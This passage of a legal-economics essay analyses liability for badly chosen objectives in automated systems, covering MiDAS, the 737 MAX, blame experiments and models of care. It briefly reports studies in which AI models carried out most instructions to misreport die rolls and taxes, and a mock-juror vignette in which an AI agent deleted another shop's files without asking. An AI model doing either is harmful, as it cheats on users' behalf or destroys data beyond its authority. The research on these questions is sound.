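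The best-known error rate, 93%, comes from the agency's own review of 22,427 cases, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). A summary of an earlier appeal, the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), instead credits the figure to the state's Auditor General. But the audit had a different figure: only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding, according to OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People who appeal are more likely to be innocent, so the appeal results probably overstate the error rate for everyone.

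The agency's full review, finished in August 2017, is more useful because it covered people who had never appealed. SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* reports that the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that started with the computer and then went to an investigator. Human review seems to have helped, but nearly half of those findings were still wrong, so automation was not the only problem. An update from that May, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), points to the rule as a cause. In the cases with some staff involvement, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wages in 72% of the reversals made by then.

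#### Who wrote the rule and who objected

*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2021 trial court opinion from the Eastern District of Michigan, gives the fullest account of who chose what. Michigan wanted as much automation as possible and hired a consultancy, CSG Government Solutions, to advise on it. CSG helped write the tender, which required a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". CSG also recommended spreading earnings across the quarter when the employer hadn't responded and the claimant hadn't given credible figures. The software company FAST Enterprises then configured its standard product to do all this.

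Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had run the agency and later headed its policy group, testified that he had advised against the fraud decision trees and that his advice "went unheeded". He was a defendant by then, so he had a reason to stress his warnings, and he admitted that he had never reviewed whether income spreading was legal. CSG had suggested that the questionnaire state clearly that it concerned fraud, but the agency ignored that too. In August 2015 Moffett-Massey switched off the automatic findings after her staff told her the system was finding fraud too often.

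So the state had warnings from inside and outside before it acted. CSG knew of the problems by June 2015 at the latest, when the Auditor General published a report. It is less clear what FAST knew. But nobody needed software expertise to see that wages from March are poor evidence of work in January, or that people fail to answer letters for innocent reasons.

#### How the claims ended

Five claimants were still suing when the contractors asked the trial judge, David Lawson, to rule for them without a trial. FAST argued that it had followed the agency's directions in good faith, which is close to the specification defence. Lawson refused the request. He held that the good-faith defence protects private parties who relied on the law as it stood, and Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims. FAST had also promised that its product would comply with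 state and federal law. Lawson found FAST's argument about causation more compelling than CSG's because FAST may have had little control over the policies, but he left causation for a jury to decide.

Lawson's test for causation was quite different from the one in the CoreLogic case. Arroyo sued under the Fair Housing Act, where foreseeability alone does not establish causation. The Michigan claimants sued under a federal civil rights statute, and Lawson asked mainly whether the contractors could have foreseen the state's wrongful findings. Under the Second Circuit's approach, CSG might well have avoided liability, since the state made its own decisions after receiving the advice.

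In June 2023 the Sixth Circuit gave Moffett-Massey and Geskey immunity. The judges agreed that income spreading made no sense. But public officials are immune from such suits unless they break clearly established law, and no earlier case had established that the questionnaires and notices violated these claimants' rights. By then only four claimants remained, and all of them had a chance to appeal before the state took any money. The trial court had refused to let them represent everyone else accused through MiDAS.

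The contractors settled in January 2024, according to *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024). The settlement was for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Lawyers for CSG and FAST each said their client would have won at trial, and the article quotes a statement that the plaintiffs had conceded FAST "was not responsible for any of the alleged harms".

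The state paid far more in a separate case, which it settled for $20 million after the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek money from the state (CBS News, *Michigan to pay $20M to people wrongly accused of fraud*). A judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,000 people shared the money (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024).

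The state paid $20 million and the contractors $180,000, a gap that is so large because the state's case covered thousands of people and the contractors' covered four. Per person, the state paid roughly $6,700 and the contractors $45,000, before legal fees. The difference in totals therefore doesn't mean that the state was about a hundred times more to blame.

### The 737 MAX: requirements from the aircraft maker

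MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, is a more distant comparison because it had no learned model or open-ended target. When a sensor indicated that the plane's nose was too high, the software pushed the nose down. Fortune (2025) reports that Boeing added MCAS to help account for the plane's larger engines and left it out of the manuals. A supplier, Rockwell Collins (now Collins Aerospace), wrote the code to Boeing's requirements.

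Two Boeing 737 Max planes crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, the flight-control software MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down because of faulty readings from one sensor, according to PBS's *Boeing won't face criminal charge over 737 Max crashes that killed hundreds*. The software responded to those readings as Boeing had specified.

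Investigators traced much of the problem to those requirements. A US House committee's final report in 2020 described how Boeing first designed MCAS to act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, and only when two different kinds of measurement agreed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the second measurement and let it move the tail's stabiliser about four times as far. Boeing assumed pilots would react to an unwanted activation within about four seconds, but in a simulator in 2012 one of its own test pilots took more than ten and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked by email whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Indonesia's accident investigators named the reliance on one sensor and Boeing's assumptions about pilots among the causes of the first crash.

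A second fault on the same plane was much closer to an ordinary supplier's error. Boeing required every MAX to show an alert when the plane's two sensors disagreed. In 2017 Boeing's engineers found that the display software, which also came from a supplier, activated the alert only on planes with an optional indicator.

The supplier could have asked questions about MCAS, but it had much less of the relevant information than Boeing did. The supplier's engineers must have known that the code took its reading from one sensor at a time. Whether that was acceptable depended on how dangerous a failure would be, and Boeing made that assessment using its own assumptions about pilots. Boeing did not even tell key staff at the Federal Aviation Administration, which certified the plane, about changes to the software.

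Some victims' families also sued suppliers, including Rosemount Aerospace, which made the sensor. In November 2021 Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash. Its lawyer later said it did so because the design of MCAS "contributed to these events" (Fortune, 2024). After that the families had little to gain from proving a supplier's share of the liability, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the company that wrote the software should have questioned its instructions. In November 2025 a Chicago jury awarded more than $28 million to one victim's family, but it only had to decide the amount.

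The criminal case against Boeing ended the same month without a trial. Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed it at the Justice Department's request after Boeing agreed to a $1.1 billion deal, though he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to Claims Journal's *Boeing Avoids US Criminal Charge in 737 Max Jet Crash Case* (2025).

### Whether liability followed knowledge

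| Case | Who chose the aim | Who could see the error | Result for the builder | What decided the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreLogic | Landlord | Landlord for each applicant, vendor across landlords | Not liable | Causation under the Fair Housing Act |
| Workday | Disputed | Probably the vendor, across employers | Undecided | So far, whether a vendor can be an agent |
| MiDAS | State, with a consultant's advice | State staff, and the consultant by June 2015 | Settled for $180,000 | Settlement, after the court refused a class action |
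| 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing | No known ruling on the software's author | Boeing accepted liability |

In the two cases with the fullest evidence, MiDAS and the 737 MAX, the organisation that set the objective went ahead despite warnings from its own people. This supports holding whoever sets the objective liable. It also weakens the claim that customers innocently rely on expert builders, although Michigan did take bad advice from a consultant. Finally, it casts doubt on remedies that only give the customer more information, since Boeing and Michigan already had much of it.

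But neither case shows whether a builder benefits from its main advantage, which is being able to compare many customers. MCAS was made for one aircraft maker, and FAST had configured MiDAS to one state's policies. CoreLogic and Workday sold to many customers and could have compared their results, but the CoreLogic case ended without a finding on what the vendor knew, and the Workday case hasn't reached one. The cost score is still the better evidence on this point, because its manufacturer could confirm the bias from its own data. On this evidence, a court might reasonably start by asking what the customer knew if the system was custom-made, and what the vendor knew if it was a standard product.

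Liability depended only loosely on what each party knew. Boeing and Michigan knew the most and paid the most. But the two Michigan officials escaped liability because of a rule about clearly established law, which would have protected them even if they knew the system was accusing innocent people. The trial court limited what the contractors had to pay by refusing a class action, for reasons unrelated to how well they understood income spreading. If Boeing had gone bankrupt, the families would have had strong reason to pursue its suppliers, and there might now be a public record of what the programmers thought of their instructions.

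### What lawsuits leave out

Four prominent cases are a poor sample, because most disputes between a customer and a software supplier never reach a judgment and the settlements are often confidential. In a 1984 paper, George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that parties tend to settle when they can predict the result and go to trial when they can't. If so, cases in which one side obviously knew about the bad objective will tend to settle, and the cases that courts decide will make responsibility look more evenly divided than it usually is.

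Cases where someone corrected the objective in time are also missing. If a builder persuades a hospital before launch to predict illness instead of cost, nobody sues. Lawsuits therefore can't show how often builders notice a bad objective, only what happened on some of the occasions when nobody stopped it. Lawyers have usually handled the evidence that does come out. WinnResidential had an interest in appearing to know little about CrimSAFE's findings, and Geskey had an interest in appearing to have objected.

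Better evidence would come from the records of a broad sample of projects, including those that went well. Researchers would need the first document that states the target, every later change to it and who approved each one. They would also need dated test results from both sides, and any warnings and the replies to them. For a standard product, the most valuable record would be the vendor's own comparison of its scores with real outcomes across customers, or proof that it never made one. In *Mobley*, Workday could have to produce such a record about older applicants during the exchange of evidence. If the case settles first, the public may never see it.

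## How people give instructions and assign blame: experiments

Researchers have begun to run experiments on whether people become less careful or less honest when they hand a goal to a machine, and on how a jury would divide the blame. Lawsuits rarely answer either question. Some people give machines vague instructions to get dishonest gains without asking for them outright, and observers tend to blame a person less for a vague instruction than for an explicit one.

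### The die-roll experiments

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people who had a reason to cheat. In the first main study, 597 Americans watched ten die rolls on a screen and were paid according to the number reported for each roll, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others had to let a simple program report for them, which they instructed in one of three ways.

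| How participants reported | What a dishonest participant had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Enter a false number | About 95% |
| Through explicit rules | State which false number to report for a given roll | About 75% |
| Through example data | Pick training data in which the reports exceeded the rolls | About 50% |
| Through a goal | Turn a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

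In a follow-up, 801 people could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same. Köbis and colleagues think people avoid lying partly because they don't want to see themselves as liars. Someone who turns a dial towards profit gets the extra money without having to state the lie.

The 15% figure warrants some caution because the researchers counted every setting on the seven-setting dial except the most accurate one as at least partial cheating. Someone who picked the middle as a compromise therefore counted as dishonest. But the main result held when they relabelled the dial and when they compared the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories.

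The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions in their own words, once for a human and once for an AI model. By the writers' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for cheating, although independent raters put the share at 40%. The self-reported rate is about the same as the rate for explicit rules and far lower than the rate for the dial. People asked for no more cheating from the AI than from the human. In a similar experiment, 695 people reported earnings on which they owed a 35% "tax" to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted the AI to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

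So delegating to an AI in plain language made people only slightly more dishonest than delegating to a person, if at all. Because most agents now take requests in plain language, the dial results are a poor guide to how people instruct them. Those results are more relevant to products that offer customers a slider or a menu of targets.

Human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though the researchers paid them to do what the writer wanted. The AI models followed about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's request, while a general reminder about fairness did much less for most models. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all from 2023 or 2024, so these rates don't describe current agents. The human refusals are likely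 to remain relevant for longer, because a hospital that gives a task to software loses the employees who might have objected to it.

### What this means for a rule that depends on wording

Ferguson's remark about tools that do what someone told them to do suggests that investigators should start with the instruction. But if the law held people liable only for what they had expressly told a system to do, a log would be evidence against the participants who wrote false rules, while for those who turned the dial it would show only a preference for profit. The law would then be toughest on people who used the method that produced the least cheating by machine. It would also encourage careful people to be vague. A hospital that wanted to spend less on sick patients could tell an agent to "manage demand" and leave the rest to it. Negligence law reduces this problem, because a court can ask whether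 anyone checked how the system would interpret the goal.

The die-roll results also give builders some responsibility for how their customers state objectives, because builders design the interface. Every group had the same task and pay, and only the interface differed, yet honesty fell from 75% with explicit rules to 15% with the dial. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding designs that make it easier for people to claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret an instruction. A ranking product with a built-in check on whom it leaves out would follow this advice.

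However, these experiments are better evidence about evasiveness than about carelessness. Participants could see the correct number on the screen, so they knew what an honest report would be. A hospital that uses predicted cost to measure medical need in good faith doesn't know it has made a mistake. No participant had to choose a measure for anything that hard to measure. Participants also acted alone, could earn a bonus of at most 60 cents from the die rolls, and faced no risk of a lawsuit. A hospital has lawyers and committees, which might make it more careful or let each person assume that someone else has checked.

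People also delegated to evade responsibility before they had AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an older experiment in which participants chose another person to decide how much money to give away. They tended to choose whoever would give the least, and donations fell. The paper itself found that delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a game where everyone risks a loss if the group contributes too little. Delegation may therefore do less damage when people share an interest in a good outcome, as a hospital and its software supplier sometimes do.

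### The "moral crumple zone"

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can wrongly blame the nearest human operator for harm caused by an automated system that the operator barely controls. The operator takes the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge of the water level in the reactor, so the operators had to infer it from a separate tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. The plant's managers had also ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters.

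The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board, is another example, and it more closely resembles a specification error. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes Elish's argument that the autopilot had not malfunctioned by the standards of its certification, so the pilot was "the only possible malfunction". A cost score that passes every accuracy test could put a doctor in the same position. In the paper's own example, a medical chatbot recommends a drug the patient shouldn't take, and people blame the nurse whose job was to check its advice. Porter and colleagues add that this pattern has a practical cause, since the nearest operator is often the easiest party to sue.

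Elish also discussed the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber. Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often people blame the operator too much.

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether people blame automated drivers more or less than human ones. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) told participants about Hank, a driver whose brakes fail as he approaches a pedestrian. Hank could change lanes but doesn't, and the car's software fails to override him. When both the driver and the car made mistakes like these, people blamed the car less. But a 2021 study by Matija Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in the situations it tested.

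### Less blame for a vague goal

The closest test of how instructions affect blame is *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026). British and American participants read about an AI system that hacked hundreds of bank accounts after a request from a user. In one version, the user told it to make money by breaking into the accounts. In another, the user told it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI chose the method. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. The user's rating was about 87 for the explicit instruction and 50 for the vague one, while the AI's rose from 47 to 74.

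This difference is partly reasonable, because only the explicit instruction showed that Brown wanted a crime. But the die-roll experiments suggest that some people choose a goal over a rule because they want the dishonest result without having to ask for it. If a legal rule relies on jurors' intuitions, and jurors treat all vague goals as innocent, those people will escape much of the blame.

Carro and Lagnado also ran a version that included the AI's developer. In the case where Brown gave the explicit instruction, the developer knew from safety tests that the AI could help attack banks but released it anyway. Brown scored 87.5 for blame, the developer 77.8 and the AI 49.2. In the case where Brown gave the vague instruction, the developer had failed to run adequate tests. Brown scored 36.4, the developer 82.2 and the AI 68.5.

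Jurors may put too much blame on the person nearest the harm, as Elish argues, mainly when nobody tells them about the others involved. When the instruction was vague, participants blamed Brown far less than the developer, even though he had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised when the developer expected users to watch it continuously. But the story told them exactly what the developer had done wrong. When Carro and Lagnado left the developer out, participants gave Brown about 13 points more. It is therefore important for the patient's lawyer to obtain the documents that show who chose the target.

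These scores have limited use for dividing damages. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so the scores don't add up to 100, and a blame score of 82 doesn't mean the developer should pay 82% of the loss. The two versions also differed in both the instruction and the developer's conduct.

### When jurors cannot blame the AI

People often blame the machine itself. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) surveyed 3,315 US residents about responsibility and punishment for AI programs, robots, humans, and others such as manufacturers. As its title suggests, people wanted to punish AI systems in ways that existing law does not allow. According to *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), earlier research mostly found that people blame AI systems more than simple machines such as vending machines, but less than humans. Since an AI system can't pay damages,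 a court has to assign its share of the blame to someone else.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where that share goes, using 199 Americans as mock jurors. Each juror judged two of four invented cases in which a victim lost $100,000. In the first, a scammer used fake recordings of a woman's voice to convince her husband that someone had kidnapped her. In the second, a man with kidney disease followed a diet plan and a friend's advice to fast. In the third, an editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system that later leaked it. In the fourth, an AI agent deleted a shop's data.

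The data-loss case is the closest to a badly chosen objective. A restaurant owner shared a server with the shop and asked the agent to fix his slow website. The agent found that the server was full and, without asking, deleted old files, most of which belonged to the shop.

The jurors first learned a simplified legal test of fault, then went through three phases. In the first, they divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. Of the 190 who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. In the second phase, the researchers told the jurors that an AI system isn't a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

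Three jurors first divided the blame in the leaked-novel case the same way, with 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. The table shows their second answers. The last two columns apply if the victim's share reduces the damages and each defendant pays only its own share.

| Juror | Victim | Company | User | Victim's damages if both can pay | Victim's damages if the user has no money |
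|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| B | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| C | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Juror B increased everyone else's share in proportion. Juror C shifted blame onto the victim and the user, and gave the company less than before.

Nguyen and colleagues call such shifts "blame leakage". Jurors had given the AI some fault in 97 verdicts, and in 71 of these (73%) at least part of that fault moved to the victim or the user. But this count includes jurors like B, and it is based on the assumption that the company should absorb the AI's whole share, as an employer would for an employee. When the researchers counted only shifts that went beyond a proportional increase, they found 26 in 95 verdicts (27%). That figure is better evidence of misplaced blame, because American courts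 usually divide an insolvent party's share in proportion to the others' fault. Those 26 verdicts are only about 7% of all the verdicts they analysed. Some of the shifts could be second thoughts. The researchers reminded jurors of their first answers, but the study had no comparison group that simply answered twice.

Blame would probably shift to the victim less often in the hospital example. The shop owner had ignored advice to back up his files, and jurors assigned him 41% of the fault on average. A patient who has never heard of the ranking has done nothing comparable. The more likely risk is that blame would shift to the doctor or the hospital employee who used the system.

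### Whether legal consequences change the verdict

In the third phase, the jurors learned how their percentages would translate into money, and a calculator displayed the result as they typed. A third of them learned only rules under which payments change gradually. The rest also learned a rule with a threshold. Under one such rule, a victim who was at least 50% at fault got nothing. Under another, as in Texas, a defendant was jointly and severally liable only if it was at least 51% at fault.

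Few jurors changed their findings enough to alter the outcome. Among those who had learned a threshold rule, 10 of 258 verdicts (3.9%) crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among those who had not. None of the four threshold rules had a statistically significant effect by itself, but together they made findings for the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely, which was significant.

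The jurors who did cross a threshold gave other reasons or none. One cut the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the claim, but gave almost the same explanation as before. Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51% after assuming that it had promised to keep the novel safe, though no such promise was in the case description.

Nguyen and colleagues use these results to argue for joint and several liability among companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. They think jurors are unlikely to invent fault just to make a rich company pay. The data partly support this, but do not rule out an effect of up to 15 percentage points under the 51% rule. A 2012 study of real verdicts by Eli Best and John Donohue gives another reason for caution. It found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than half the fault in states where doing so would bar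 the claim. Those states may differ in other ways, but the juries were deciding real people's compensation.

### What the experiments leave open about firms and juries

The mock jurors all had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed at least 100 earlier online studies. Each worked alone, typically for about 48 minutes. Real jurors hear witnesses and opposing lawyers and must reach a verdict together. Discussion might correct a mistake like Juror C's, or one confident juror might persuade the others to make it too.

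A bigger limitation for specification errors is the choice of parties. Nguyen and colleagues compared a victim, a deployer and a user, who was always an individual. In every case, one company had both developed and deployed the AI. The researchers left the split between developer and deployer to contract law, reasoning that both are usually companies that can negotiate over risk. But in a state with relative fault, a jury may have to assign percentages of fault to a hospital and a software firm before anyone applies an indemnity.

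An earlier study, published in 2023 by Gabriel Lima and colleagues and summarised by Nguyen and colleagues, comes somewhat closer to the question of who should pay. People held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more. They may have thought developers were more at fault, or only that developers have more money. The study doesn't show what people would think if the customer were a large hospital that had insisted on the objective.

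### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have asked jurors to divide fault between a client that chose the objective and a builder that carried it out. Researchers could run one with the hospital example. Every juror would read about the same patient, who had a stroke after a ranking based on predicted cost passed her over. Three versions would differ only in who chose cost as the target: the hospital, in its contract; the firm, after a vague request from the hospital; or the hospital, from a menu the firm offered. Half the jurors in each version would also learn that the firm had warned the hospital about the target.

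The jurors would divide 100% of the fault between the hospital and the firm. Suppose their answers varied about as much as Carro and Lagnado's blame scores, with a standard deviation of around 30 points. Each of the six groups would then need about 140 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Jurors could then discuss the same cases in groups to test whether deliberation changes the result. Adding a doctor who had relied on the score would test for a moral crumple zone. Another version, in which the firm's model was meant to predict illness but malfunctioned, would test whether jurors distinguish a malfunction from a specification error.

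If jurors assigned the firm a much smaller share of the fault when the hospital had dictated the target, relative fault could reduce the firm's liability much as the specification defence does, without excusing the firm completely. If the firm's share barely changed, jurors would be treating the firm much as product liability law does. And if the hospital's share fell when it made a vague request, juries would be rewarding the kind of vagueness that the die-roll experiments give reason to worry about.

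None of the experiments described here varied who was liable, so they can't show whether liability would make people choose objectives more carefully. Testing that would require an experiment in which participants choose objectives instead of judging them. Participants could pick a measure for ranking patients and decide whether to pay a small fee to check which patients it would miss. The researchers would vary whether the participant, the builder or nobody had to pay for any harm.

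## What economic models predict about care over objectives

Economists judge a liability rule mainly by how it changes people's behavior before an injury occurs. In the hospital example, they would ask how much the hospital and the software firm each spend on checking the target if one or both must pay for injuries. Supporters of hospital liability expect the threat of damages to make the hospital choose the target more carefully, while supporters of firm liability expect it to make the firm test its product. Both expectations are reasonable, so the disagreement is about which kind of care is more important for the law to preserve.

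### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that a loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the damages it would save, and a court doesn't have to work out which precautions those were.

Writers on AI often give this role to the developer. An article in Lawfare does so because developers choose the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread the cost through their prices. In *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, Li, Faure and Havu (2022) agree about risks that arise in design, because developers hold information that outsiders can't easily get or understand. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue supports liability without fault for physical harm under certain conditions,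 including that the remaining risk is insurable, but he reaches a different conclusion about AI that gives financial or legal advice.

Which party could have avoided a bad objective at the lowest cost depends on what information would have exposed the mistake. The manufacturer's own data would have exposed the problem with the cost score. But suppose a hospital wanted to keep frail patients out of the emergency department and asked for a ranking by number of chronic conditions. The manufacturer could test that ranking for months without finding the mistake, unless the hospital explained its aim.

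*Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests dividing responsibility by type of risk. The provider of an AI agent would be responsible for actions outside the scope the user had authorised, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding warnings. An honest but badly chosen instruction fits neither description. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) raises a more basic problem with holding only one party liable. If several parties can each reduce the harm, any that faces no liability will invest too little in doing so.

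### A worked example

The economist John Prather Brown set out the standard model of care in 1973, and Steven Shavell later developed it. Let s be what the objective-setter spends on care, b what the builder spends, p(s, b) the resulting probability of harm, and H the size of the harm. The best outcome for society is the one that minimises

s + b + p(s, b)H

Suppose a bad ranking has a 10% chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm. The hospital can spend $20,000 to review whether the target suits the programme, and the firm can spend $10,000 to test the scores against diagnoses. Each step halves the probability of harm.

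| Care taken | Cost of care | Probability of harm | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Hospital's review only | $20,000 | 5% | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Firm's test only | $10,000 | 5% | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Both | $30,000 | 2.5% | $25,000 | $55,000 |

The firm is the cheapest cost avoider, but society does best if the hospital takes care too, because the hospital's review costs $20,000 and prevents $25,000 of expected harm even after the firm has run its test. We assume for now that both parties can pay in full and make no deals with each other about care.

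If only the hospital is liable, the firm has no reason to test. The hospital expects to pay $100,000 in damages without the review and $50,000 with it, so it spends the $20,000 on the review. The total cost is $70,000.

If only the firm is liable, it runs the test for the same reason and the hospital skips the review. The total cost is $60,000, lower than under hospital liability because the firm's precaution is cheaper.

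An equal split also yields $60,000, because it motivates the firm but not the hospital. The firm tests regardless of what the hospital does, because its half of the saving is at least $12,500. After the test, the hospital's half of the saving from a review is $12,500, less than the review's $20,000 cost, so the hospital skips it.

No other fixed split does better. If the firm tests, the hospital must bear at least 80% of the damages for its review to be worthwhile. If the hospital reviews, the firm must bear at least 40% for its test to be worthwhile. Those shares add up to 120%, so no split can meet both conditions. If the hospital bears 70% and the firm 30%, for example, each takes care only if it expects the other not to.

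Sharing works better for a standard product. If the firm sells the same ranking to twenty hospitals with the same risks, it pays for the test once and reduces its damages at all twenty. It then needs only a 2% share of the loss, and both parties take care under any split that leaves each hospital with between 80% and 98%. Wide sales therefore reduce the share a builder must bear before it takes care, which will surprise anyone who thinks they justify putting most of the loss on the builder.

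Under negligence, the court requires the hospital to review and the firm to test, and a party that did so owes nothing. If the firm has tested, a hospital that skips the review faces a 5% chance of paying the full $1,000,000, an expected loss of $50,000, so it prefers to spend $20,000 on the review. The firm makes the same comparison with its $10,000 test, so both take care and the total is $55,000. Negligence achieves this, and the splits do not, because it makes a careless party risk the whole loss.

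That result depends on the court setting the right standard. If the court deferred to an industry custom of never checking the target, nobody would take care and the total would be $100,000. Even with the right standard, patients bear the remaining $25,000 of expected harm. Li and colleagues point to another problem, which is that parties who have met the standard have no reason to limit how much of the activity they do. If a new customer would gain $20,000 from the ranking after paying for care, the sale would go ahead even though patients would bear $25,000 in expected harm.

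A combined rule avoids both problems. Suppose the hospital pays if it skipped its review, and the firm is strictly liable otherwise. The hospital reviews to escape liability, and the firm tests because it pays for whatever harm remains. The total is still $55,000, and injured patients receive compensation. Li and colleagues similarly recommend strict liability for developers and fault-based liability for most operators. They would make operators strictly liable only for extremely dangerous uses, and limit developers' liability to risks that science could predict at the time.

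### When the hospital can buy the test

If only the hospital is liable, it can still pay the firm to run the test. After its own review, the hospital expects to pay $50,000 in damages, and the test would reduce that to $25,000. The hospital would therefore pay up to $25,000 for a test that costs the firm $10,000. Any price between those amounts leaves both better off, and the total cost falls to $55,000. If only the firm is liable, it can get the same result by offering the hospital a discount of between $20,000 and $25,000 in return for a review.

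The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that parties who can bargain freely and know all the relevant facts will agree on the right precautions, whichever of them is legally liable for the loss. The law still has to make one of them liable, because the patient takes no part in the bargain.

Specification errors make such deals less likely. A hospital that has never doubted its target has no reason to buy a test of it. A hospital would also need to know whether the firm ran the test properly, since a firm that owes no damages could take the money and write a reassuring report. An indemnity would make the firm bear the cost of a poor test. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) suggests that Microsoft's promise to protect paying customers from copyright claims over its AI's output could work this way, by committing Microsoft to invest more in avoiding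 infringement.

### When the hospital cannot pay

Now suppose the hospital is a small clinic with assets of $150,000 and no insurance, and it alone is liable. It can't lose more than it has, so a $1,000,000 injury costs it no more than a $150,000 one. Without any care, it expects to pay $15,000. The review would cost $20,000 and save it $7,500, and even the firm's $10,000 test isn't worth buying. So nobody takes care, and the total cost returns to $100,000, of which patients bear $85,000.

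The clinic would buy the test only if it had at least $200,000, and add a review only if it had at least $800,000. These figures ignore that spending on care leaves less money to pay damages. A negligence rule doesn't solve the problem either. If the firm tests, a clinic that skips the review expects to lose only $7,500, so it breaks the rule. A start-up with $150,000 would also skip its test if only the builder were liable.

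Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier analysed a similar problem in 2005, for products whose users injure other people. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) summarises their finding that liability for the user alone works best if users can pay. If they can't, it may be better to make the manufacturer pay the shortfall. Under that rule, the firm in the example would owe the $850,000 left after the clinic had paid its $150,000. The firm would then run the test, because doing so would save it $42,500, and the total would fall to $60,000. The firm would also gain $21,250 from a review by the clinic, so it could profitably contribute the $16,250 that the clinic would need to make a review worthwhile. Joint and several liability has the same effect if the firm is one of the liable parties, an advantage that doesn't show up when only fixed splits are compared.

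Compulsory insurance is another possible remedy, if insurers ask about targets. *Delegation Rights* suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to hold insurance or post a bond, and a legislator could require the same of customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that insurers can control risks only as far as liability extends. Insurers would have no reason to ask about targets if the law never made anyone pay for a bad one.

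### When the court cannot see who took care

Negligence gave the best result in the example because the court knew what each party had done. That may be harder to establish for a hospital's review than for a firm's test, which leaves code, data and results. The review may be a conversation about what the programme is for, and the minutes won't show how carefully people considered the question.

If the court can verify only whether the firm tested, it can make the firm pay when it didn't and the hospital pay in every other case. The firm then tests to avoid liability. The hospital reviews because it knows it will bear the remaining harm, and reviewing saves it $25,000. The total is again $55,000, although the court never had to judge the hospital's review. More generally, the remaining loss should fall on the party whose care is harder to observe.

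Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, discuss a rule of this kind, under which an AI's manufacturer is liable if the system falls below a required level of accuracy and its user is liable otherwise. They warn that courts would struggle to set that level and to measure what the manufacturer had invested. This rule is nearly the reverse of the one Li and colleagues favour. Li and colleagues stress that outsiders can learn little about a developer's work, whereas Obidzinski and Oytana assume that nobody can observe the user's thinking.

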